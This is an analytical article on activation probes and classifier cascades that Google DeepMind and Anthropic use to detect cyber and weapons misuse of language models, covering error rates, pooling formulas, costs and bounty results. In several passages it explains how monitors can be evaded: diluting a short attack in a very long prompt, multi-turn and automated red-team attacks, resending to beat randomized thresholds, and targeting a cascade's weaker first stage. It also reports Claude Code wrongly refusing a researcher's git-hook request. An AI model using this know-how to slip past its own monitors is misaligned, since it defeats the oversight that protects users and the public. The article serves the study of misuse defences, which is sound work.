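The team originally gave misses a weight of 1. This kept false alarms low but let too many attacks through, so they raised the weight to 5 and published both sets of results. The table shows the error rates of the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
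| Ordinary long prompts | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Hard negatives, short | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Hard negatives, several turns | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| *Misses* | | |
| Short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Attacks over several turns | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks | 7.67% | 2.41% |
| Automated red teaming | 69.61% | 42.46% |

Raising the weight on misses roughly halved the share of short attacks that the probe missed, but more than tripled false alarms on ordinary short prompts. The change in threshold may not explain all of this, because a new weighting could also select a different probe. The team trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data.

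Doubling the weight on ordinary traffic would raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms and increase misses. A higher weight on hard negatives would have the same effect if the validation data contained any. Multiplying all three weights by the same number would not change the threshold.

With either threshold in the table, the probe would raise too many false alarms to block users on its own. Suppose the 1,000 harmful exchanges among 10 million in the earlier example resembled the short attacks in the test. With misses weighted 5, the probe would catch about 914 attacks and raise about 70,000 false alarms, a precision of 1.3%. With misses weighted 1, it would catch about 833 and raise about 21,000 false alarms, a precision of 3.8%. The true precision could be higher, because the ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding, and requests for other things, such as recipes,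 may trigger fewer false alarms.

False alarms would be much more frequent for people who work in security. At a false-positive rate of 6.71% on the short hard negatives, someone who sends twenty similar requests would have about a 75% chance of at least one flag, if flags on different requests were independent.

The weights also determine which method ranks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, answers yes or no rather than giving a score, so it has no threshold to adjust and made the same mistakes under both weightings. But its rank fell from first of 16 methods with misses weighted 5 to eighth of 15 with misses weighted 1. An ordinary attention probe came third with misses weighted 1, even though it missed 92.21% of long attacks. Because a weighted total can look good even when a system misses almost all attacks of one kind, developers who use one also have to check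 the separate error rates.

The choice of weighting also affects the paper's headline comparison between probes and language models. Under the final weighting, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted error of 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, both lower than the best probe's 2.50% and the selected probe's 2.64%. Under the earlier weighting, the selected probe was slightly ahead of both models. Kramár and colleagues write in one place that their best probe outperforms all the language models they tested, which is not true under the final weighting. Elsewhere they describe the results fairly, saying in effect that the probes are comparable to a language model at a small fraction of the cost.

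### A short attack in a very long prompt

The probes performed similarly on short prompts, but some barely worked on long ones because of how those probes combine the scores of individual tokens.

Let x_j be the activations for token j of a prompt with n tokens, taken from a layer halfway through the model. A linear probe with weight vector w and mean pooling gives the score

(1/n) Σ_j w·x_j.

In the other probes, a small neural network first turns each x_j into a shorter list y_j. They then use one or more "heads", each of which can learn to look for a different pattern. The attention probe is the one from the high-stakes study with several heads added together, where q_h sets each token's weight and v_h its value:

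Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) (v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ].

Kramár and colleagues introduce an alternative called MultiMax, in which each head takes only the highest value at any token:

Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

The probe they selected for further experiments takes the maximum of rolling means over ten tokens, with attention weights inside each window. For one head, if W_t is the window that ends at token t, the score is

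max_t [ Σ_{j in W_t} exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_{j in W_t} exp(q·y_j) ].

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt and flags the prompt if the mean is above 0. In a 200-token prompt, half the tokens belong to a harmful request and score +5, and the other half score −1. The mean is +2, so the probe flags the prompt. If the user then adds 900,000 tokens of harmless code, each scoring −1, the mean falls to −0.9993 and the probe misses the attack. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a long prompt with no attack in it would have almost the same mean, −1.

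Attention only delays the problem. Suppose the probe has learned to give each harmful token about 148 times the weight of a harmless one (the ratio when q·y is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for the rest). In the short prompt, the harmful tokens get over 99% of the weight, and the score is +4.96. In the long prompt, the 900,100 harmless tokens reduce the harmful request's share to 1.6%, and the score is −0.90. MultiMax and the maximum of rolling means both give +5 for either prompt because they don't average over the whole prompt.

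The experiment produced the same pattern:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, peak of moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, trained as such | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
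| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks but nearly all long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. The attention probe missed even fewer short attacks, 9.98%. When Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax, they say that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but in the table the attention probe raises none on ordinary long prompts and misses most long attacks.

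Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores +5. A 200-token prompt then has a 0.02% chance of containing such a token, but a 900,000-token prompt has a chance of about 59%. With MultiMax, that one token is enough to raise a false alarm. A rolling mean is more robust. If the nine other tokens in the window score −1 and all ten count equally, the average is only −0.4. A very high attention weight on the stray token can undermine this protection. Still, the selected probe flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts, while three probes trained or scored with MultiMax flagged between 7.76% and 82.14%.

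Training on long prompts also solves the problem, as the table shows, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A single prompt of a million tokens produces a million lists of activations, and the full set didn't fit into the memory of Google's processors, so the team had to build software that moved the data in and out during training. The expense might be justified for one final probe, but it would be harder to bear for a developer who has to retrain probes whenever the underlying model changes, or who wants to try many designs.

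Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 variants. It rediscovered MultiMax early on, and its final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of ordinary long prompts, similar to the selected probe's error rates. The search worked because the team had already reduced probe quality to a single score, but this also made it sensitive to flaws in that score. Some apparent improvements were due only to lucky random starting points. In a related search for red-team prompts, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing answer as a success.

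On 12 public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, the team found that ordinary attention probes did about as well as any other design, including the new ones. A developer whose inputs are all short may not need a rolling window. But it is hard to know in advance that inputs will stay short, since users can paste in as much code as the service accepts.

The team also tested shifts other than length, and the selected probe performed worse on some of them. It missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of the red-team prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer, 13.51% and 20.65%, but flagged about twice as many hard negatives. On the known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.41% and Flash missed 8.74%. Kramár and colleagues point out that some of these errors may come from wrong labels. They also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce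 the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Asking a language model about the middle

The probe and the language model do well on different kinds of prompts, so combining them can work better than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues tested this with their two-threshold cascade, in which Gemini classifies only the prompts whose probe scores fall between the thresholds.

To find the two thresholds, the team starts with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They sort the prompts by probe score and gradually let the probe decide more of them, clearing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each step, they hand over prompts from whichever end adds the least weighted error per language model call saved. They can treat the two ends separately because clearing low-scoring prompts doesn't affect what happens to high-scoring ones. This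 produces a curve of the lowest error available for each number of language model calls.

Handing prompts to the probe can even reduce the error. Suppose the 1,000 prompts with the lowest probe scores are all harmless, but the language model would wrongly flag three of them. Letting the probe clear them avoids 1,000 calls to the language model and removes three false alarms. As more prompts go to the probe, it eventually starts to make more mistakes than the language model would, and the best cascade stops just before that point.

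An operator with a fixed budget might want a point on the curve between those given by two pairs of thresholds. It could reach that point by picking one of the pairs at random for each prompt. The team advises caution, because an attacker could then resend the same request until the random choice let it through. The point with the lowest error never requires random choice, so an operator concerned only with accuracy can use one fixed pair of thresholds.

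In the paper's main comparison, the best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than the language models, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts it passes on. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can achieve a lower error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

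These figures aren't fully consistent. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them, if those passed on were of average length. The estimate of one-fiftieth may refer to a different point on the curve, where the cascade passes on fewer prompts and still does slightly better than Flash. An appendix also gives the share for the best cascade as about 3%, not 8%. The cascade is far cheaper than Flash by any of these figures, but an operator couldn't use them to plan a budget. The share passed on would also differ in real traffic, because the test data contained many more attacks than a public service normally receives.

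A developer can't assume that a more capable model will make a better monitor. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's "thinking", the text it generates before answering. With this prompt, Pro flagged less often than Flash. It missed 16.01% of short attacks, compared with 8.58% for Flash, and flagged 6.71% of short hard negatives, compared with 14.09%. Eight other prompts changed the balance between false alarms and misses, but none reduced both.

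The size of the cascade's advantage is uncertain. The 95% intervals around most of the results overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the order of the methods. The intervals also measure different kinds of uncertainty. A probe's interval shows how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while a language model's shows how much it might change with another sample of test prompts. The probe's interval leaves out this sampling uncertainty, which can be considerable. For example, the published rates for multi-turn hard negatives are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, where a single mistake would change the rate by 1.64 percentage points.

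The team also drew the cascade's curve by trying different thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied so little, but choosing the best point on a curve after seeing the results still makes that point look somewhat better than it is. Some comparisons are much firmer. When they resampled the training runs, the selected probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, about as often as chance would predict.

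### From the experiment to the product

The research informed the probes that a separate group at Google added to public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues do not publish what the deployed system does when a probe flags a prompt. The paper says only that a system can run "a misuse mitigation" instead of continuing to generate an answer, which could mean anything from a second check to a refusal. It also gives no error rates from live traffic. The rates in this section come from an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the deployed probes may use different weights, thresholds and training data.

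Google's choice of probe design is also uncertain. *Speculative Probing* (2026), a later study of ways to monitor language models, calls MultiMax, one of its baselines, a "production-style probe". But the DeepMind team selected a probe that used rolling means for further experiments, and its paper doesn't identify the probe in the product.

Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February, a month after the probe study. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside page that tracks such documents, Google stated that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the more serious "critical" level, and that mitigations remained active. These thresholds for the model's abilities are unrelated to the probe thresholds, which concern what a particular user has asked for. However, a more capable model could make each missed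 attack more harmful, which strengthens the case for giving misses a higher weight.

The same month, Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) reported on a Google investigation of hackers who had used Gemini for phishing and malware. Google said it had disabled the accounts involved and updated its safeguards. The report doesn't connect the disabled accounts to probes, and investigators can find such accounts in other ways.

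Google has been more specific about what follows a check in versions of Gemini that carry out tasks for users. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan web pages and emails for hidden instructions before Gemini acts on them. Another component examines commands with fast fixed rules and a slower review by a language model, and Gemini is supposed to ask the user for confirmation before it takes a high-impact action. Unlike the cyber-misuse probes, these checks address cases where an outsider manipulates Gemini or Gemini takes an unsafe shortcut. Asking for confirmation works well in those cases because the user is usually the person at risk. It would do little against cyber misuse, where the user may be the attacker and would approve the action.

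## Blocking answers as they are written: Anthropic's probe and classifier cascade

The probes in Google's experiment classified requests. A probe can also keep scoring the exchange while the model answers, and a program can cut the answer off when the score gets too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, and a second classifier evaluates those that score high enough.

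The system's name comes from the way Anthropic makes the training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote harmless and harmful examples to fit the rules. That first system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. The new one classifies the answer together with the request, because an answer can be hard to judge by itself. "Keep it at 60 degrees for two hours" could come from a recipe or from instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

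### Judging an answer before it is finished

Chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it, so the classifier has to score the answer after each token, using only what the model has written so far. If it waited for the last word, the service would have to hold back every answer until it was complete or show harmful answers in full before catching them.

This is difficult because each training label covers a whole exchange and doesn't mark where the harm begins. Most harmful answers begin harmlessly. *Kelp* (2025), a study of another monitor that checks answers as they are written, used a language model to find the first harmful word in sample answers. It was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of them.

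Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on the history of a poison, then one explains how to make it and the other explains why governments banned it. At a given point in the shared paragraph, the probe gives both answers the same probability of harm, p. Ordinary training adds a penalty of −log(p) for the harmful answer to one of −log(1 − p) for the harmless answer, and the sum is lowest at p = 0.5. The probe would learn to give a harmless paragraph a 50% probability of harm, and a program that stopped answers at 0.5 would stop both.

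### Smoothing the scores and weighting the mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. Let x_t be the activations at token t. Their probe reads every layer of the model, so x_t consists of the lists from all layers joined end to end. The probe's raw score, before the sigmoid, is z_t = w·x_t + b. The first change replaces each raw score with the average of the last 16:

z̄_t = (1/16) Σ_{k=0}^{15} z_{t−k}.

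Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and the sixteenth, an odd word in a harmless sentence, scores +12. The average is −3, so the odd word doesn't cause a false alarm. If instead a run of tokens scoring −4 is followed by harmful tokens scoring +4, the average rises above zero at the ninth harmful token. Smoothing prevents some false alarms but slightly delays detection. Cunningham and colleagues tried several window lengths and got the best results at around 16 tokens. Much shorter and much longer windows did worse.

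The second change is a loss function that gives some positions in the answer more weight than others. If y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the penalty for an exchange is

L = Σ_t w_t · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ).

CE is the cross-entropy penalty from ordinary training. The temperature τ works as it did in the softmax probe for high-stakes conversations, and Anthropic's team set it to 1. The softmax here determines how much each position's mistake counts during training, whereas in the earlier probe it combined token scores into one score for the conversation. Anthropic's probe still gives a separate score at every token.

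The table works through an invented exchange with five smoothed scores.

| Smoothed score | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| +1 | 0.118 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| +3 | 0.874 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| *Plain average* | | 2.11 | 0.91 |
| *Weighted sum* | | 0.10 | 2.82 |

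If the exchange is harmful, the probe scored it correctly, with low scores for the harmless opening and a high one once the harm appeared. A plain average would still give a large penalty, mostly from the first two positions, but the weights remove almost all of it. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 at the end is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer, and the weights triple its penalty.

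The probe can't avoid the penalty by giving low scores throughout a harmful exchange. If all five scores were −4, the weights would be equal and the penalty would be 4.02. Training therefore pushes the probe to give a high score somewhere in the exchange, but not necessarily at the start.

In tests on recorded attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. The combination also did better than the method of Sharma and colleagues, who trained their answer classifier partly on the highest score reached so far. Training on a maximum can be unstable because only the top-scoring token affects what the classifier learns from an exchange.

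Other researchers have dealt with whole-answer labels differently. *TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor that gives each token a small risk q_t and accumulates these into

R_t = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_t).

This total can never fall. If every token in a harmless answer had a risk of 0.001, the total would reach 63% after 1,000 tokens, so the monitor has to learn to assign extremely small risks to ordinary text. An average can fall again after a suspicious phrase if it hasn't already crossed the threshold. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a monitor that stops the model after a fixed number of harmful tokens. None of these methods locates the harm exactly. *TRACE* notes that crossing the threshold doesn't show at which token the harmful content began, and the same is true of Anthropic's probe, which was trained on the same kind of labels.

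### The average used at run time

To average over a window, the program has to keep the last 16 scores for every answer in progress. Anthropic's system uses an exponential moving average instead, which needs only one stored number:

m_t = α z_t + (1 − α) m_{t−1}.

Each new score gets the weight α, and the weight of older scores shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with every token. A value of α near 0.12 gives scores the same average age as a 16-token window. In the earlier example, where one token scores +12 after a long run at −4, the moving average would rise only to −2.1. With α = 0.5 it would jump to +4, and that single token might stop the answer.

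Cunningham and colleagues don't give the α they used. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used 0.5 but applied the sigmoid to each score before averaging, which limits the effect of one token. The odd word would have brought that average to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The later team trained its probe with the window and never tried training with the moving average, so the probe runs under a slightly different rule than in training. The team was satisfied with the results, but anyone copying the design would have to choose α and set the threshold using the run-time rule.

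### From a high score to a stopped answer

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The probe uses Sonnet's own activations and runs throughout the exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the program sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

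If z_final is too high, the program blocks the rest of the answer. The table shows how this would work if the program escalated exchanges with a probe score above 0 and stopped answers with a final score above 2. The cut-offs and scores are illustrative.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a recipe | −5 | not run | none | The answer continues |
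| Chemistry homework | +3 | −4 | −0.15 | The answer continues |
| Request for help with a chemical weapon | +2 | +5 | +3.35 | The program stops the answer |
| Lecture notes on toxicology | +6 | −2 | +2.40 | The program stops the answer |
| Harmful request with a low probe score | −1 | not run | none | The answer continues |

In the homework example, the second classifier's low score outweighs the probe's.

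The toxicology lecture is wrongly blocked even though the second classifier gave it a low score. In a simpler cascade, only the second classifier's score would count, and the lecture would go through. Anthropic also includes the probe's score in the final decision, so a very high probe score can outweigh a somewhat low score from the second classifier. The probe still cannot stop an answer without a second check, whereas in the Google design a probe score above the upper threshold is enough.

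In the last row, the program never ran the second classifier because the probe's score was too low. The classifier would have given +6, for a final score of 2.15, which is enough to stop the answer. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to send such answers to the second classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to get past the weaker first stage than the second.

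The influence of the probe and the classifier on the result depends on both their weights (0.55 and 0.45) and how widely their raw scores vary, since those scores have no fixed scale. If the classifier's scores varied three times as widely as the probe's, the classifier would have about two and a half times as much influence despite its smaller weight.

### Why a probe and a classifier make a good pair

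Anthropic tested the probe on its own on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain forbidden information. None came from people whose exchanges were in the training data. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attempts, fewer than a small language model trained as a classifier and slightly more than the Haiku classifier. Versions of the probe that read fewer layers did worse.

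This measure is somewhat lenient for all the detectors. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attempt as blocked if the detector flagged it at any point, even near the end of a harmful answer, and they note that this may understate how many attempts succeeded. Because the system is meant to stop answers early, it would be useful to know how much harmful text a user could read before the flag.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers, which cost far more to run together, helped only modestly. The team's explanation is that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors have errors of equal variance v, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

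v(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging reduces the variance by only 5% at ρ = 0.9, but by 35% at ρ = 0.3. Two language models that learned the same task from the same examples are likely to make mistakes on the same exchanges, whereas a probe uses different information, the activations of the model writing the answer.

To check this, the team calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors rank the same items. It was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a useless detector that gave random scores would have an even lower correlation. The stronger evidence is that the combination let fewer attempts through than the better of its two detectors did alone. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they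 should, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

A simple cascade also benefits when its stages make different mistakes, even without averaging. As in Google's experiment, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its more compute-intensive second stage alone, because the first stage removed some of the second's false alarms. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states the general rule that requiring both monitors to flag helps when their false alarms differ, while accepting a flag from either helps when their misses differ. The rule is plausible, but the paper's experiment supports it only weakly. It used a small grammatical task, and one of the two monitors could not raise false alarms by design, so a system that required both to flag could not raise any.

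### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Anthropic measured the production system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes a shadow deployment as one where a new version of a system receives a copy of live requests, but users get only the existing version's responses. This shows how often a monitor would flag real traffic without exposing users to its mistakes. However, Anthropic could not discover false alarms through user complaints about wrongly stopped answers.

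The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one escalation in 100 ended in a flag.

The research paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including any harmful ones, although United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* calls it a false positive rate and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Since harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%, and it may be lower. The flag rate doesn't give the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, the precision would be 20%. If one in 2,500 were harmful, it would be 80%. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to measure the precision,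 and Cunningham and colleagues report no such review.

False alarms also fall unevenly across topics, which the average doesn't show. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, and it still accounts for more than half of the weight in the final score. Sharma and colleagues had already found that their classifiers increased false alarms more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. If, hypothetically, 2% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and these received all the flags, their flag rate would be 2.5%, fifty times the average. The published figures don't rule out something like this, so a chemistry student could be flagged much more often than the overall rate suggests.

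### Better than which system?

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues measured how many more of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations a guarded model refused than an unguarded one. The difference was 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which they report wasn't statistically significant. Their classifiers also guarded a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and covered only chemical weapons.

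*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides a better comparison, measuring four of Anthropic's own systems. The last column shows the number of serious weaknesses that paid testers found.

| System | Traffic flagged | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, separate request and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
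| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The flag rate was about a third lower than in the previous design. Adding the probe to the two-stage cascade greatly reduced the compute it needed but raised the flag rate by nearly 40%.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems guarded different Claude models. All four refusal rates are low enough that differences in who used the models, or for what, could plausibly explain gaps of this size. Cunningham and colleagues also describe the measurement inconsistently. The main text refers to a month of shadow deployment, but an appendix caption says the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment.

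### Where the savings come from

The cost reduction is easier to verify. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues express the cost of a cascade as

C = C₁ + f·C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on an exchange and f is the share passed on. In the two-stage cascade without a probe, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. A better second stage could therefore save very little. The expense lay in running even a small language model on everything.

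A probe reduces C₁ almost to zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055, about one-eighth of its previous value, which matches the figures in the table.

Other comparisons make the saving look larger. The paper's headline fortyfold reduction is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. A factor of about three came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software, which would have helped without a probe. The team also reports a hundredfold reduction in an experiment on its test exchanges. In production, the system escalates 5.5% of traffic, so it can reduce compute by a factor of at most 18 compared with running the second classifier on everything.

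Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the original system. The 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, which belongs to a larger and more expensive line of models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the 23.7% figure. Part of the difference comes from the choice of model, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. Still, an added cost of around 1% makes the safeguard much easier to leave switched on.

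### One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts

To test the system against determined misuse, Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 for a method that would get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. No method answered all eight questions at that level of detail.

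The production system's rate is the lowest of the four, but it is very uncertain because testers found only one vulnerability. If the system were as weak as the previous design, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as the cascade without a probe, the average would be 1.7 and the chance 48%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not, because testers learn from their failures. The test is therefore some evidence that the production system is stronger than the previous design, but almost no evidence that the probe made the cascade stronger.

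For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably helped the testers. If so, the older systems had an easier test, and the improvement over them may be larger than it looks.

Testers in the bounty programme found no method that got fully detailed answers to all the questions from the two-stage cascade, which had no probe. Experts outside the programme later found such methods, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's statement that nobody has yet found one for the production system could become outdated in the same way.

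Anthropic also claims that internal probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its output. But in the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked. They had tested their probes only on attacks aimed at other systems. The 198,000 attempts were a direct test with encouraging results, but they targeted the probe and the Haiku classifier together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

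Anthropic developed the system, designed the tests, chose the thresholds and reported the results. Cunningham and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, but outsiders can't rerun the study without Claude's activations and Anthropic's traffic. The British and American government institutes for AI security and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes and FAR.AI in the paper but don't report their findings separately.

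### Traffic that the classifiers did not read

A monitor can stop only answers that pass through it. Anthropic deliberately gives some users access to models without these blocking classifiers, and runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for attempts that the real-time ones missed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also mistakenly left its biological-weapons classifiers off from May 2025 until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

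## What happens to flagged users: cyber probes and model fallback at Anthropic

The published figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 concern weapons of mass destruction, a subject most users never raise. During 2026, Anthropic extended its safeguards to cybersecurity and then to nearly all of biology, subjects that many more people have ordinary reasons to ask about. On its newest models, the system now usually passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of stopping the answer.

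### Cyber probes in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and their colleagues at the company gave the model copies of open-source projects and standard tools for analysing them, and with its help found and confirmed more than 500 serious vulnerabilities. Because attackers could use the same ability, Anthropic added probes for cyber misuse. According to Carlini and colleagues, these measure activations while the model generates a response, which lets the company detect specific harms at scale. They don't list the harms or give thresholds or error rates, so we can learn little from their announcement about how well the probes work.

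At first, a flag didn't stop Opus 4.6 from answering, because the model had no blocking safeguards for cyber misuse. But Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic might begin to block malicious traffic in real time. They predicted that this would make legitimate research and some defensive work harder, and said they wanted to work with security researchers to address the problem.

The security practitioner jcmunera warned colleagues to expect the next model, Opus 4.7, to refuse requests that Opus 4.6 had accepted. In April 2026, the security researcher Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are small programs that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code. Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, as Helton (2026) recounts in *I'm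 Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*.

The error message linked to a form for verified access and suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model. A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work (work that could serve attack or defence). Neither Helton nor jcmunera could tell whether a probe or some other classifier had flagged them.

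### A weaker model instead of a refusal

Anthropic automated the switch to another model with Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release and gave only to vetted partners. The difference is a set of classifiers around Fable 5. When they flag a request, another Claude model answers it.

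The arrangement has changed since then. The table combines the launch announcement with two of Anthropic's help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, as of autumn 2026. Distillation here means collecting Claude's answers to train a competing model.

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 and 5.1, autumn | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
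|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers | An Opus model answers | Refusal | Refusal |
| Building frontier language models | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | An Opus model answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |

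In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Developers who reach Fable 5 through the API, the interface for other companies' software, get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up fallback.

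### Where the probes are

The launch announcement mentions only "classifiers", which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the same kind of cascade for cybersecurity as on Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags.

Anthropic mentions only classifiers for biology, distillation and building frontier models. Probes may well be involved, given the company's earlier work on weapons questions, but it hasn't said so. All four cases are therefore evidence about interventions, but only the cyber case is also evidence about probes.

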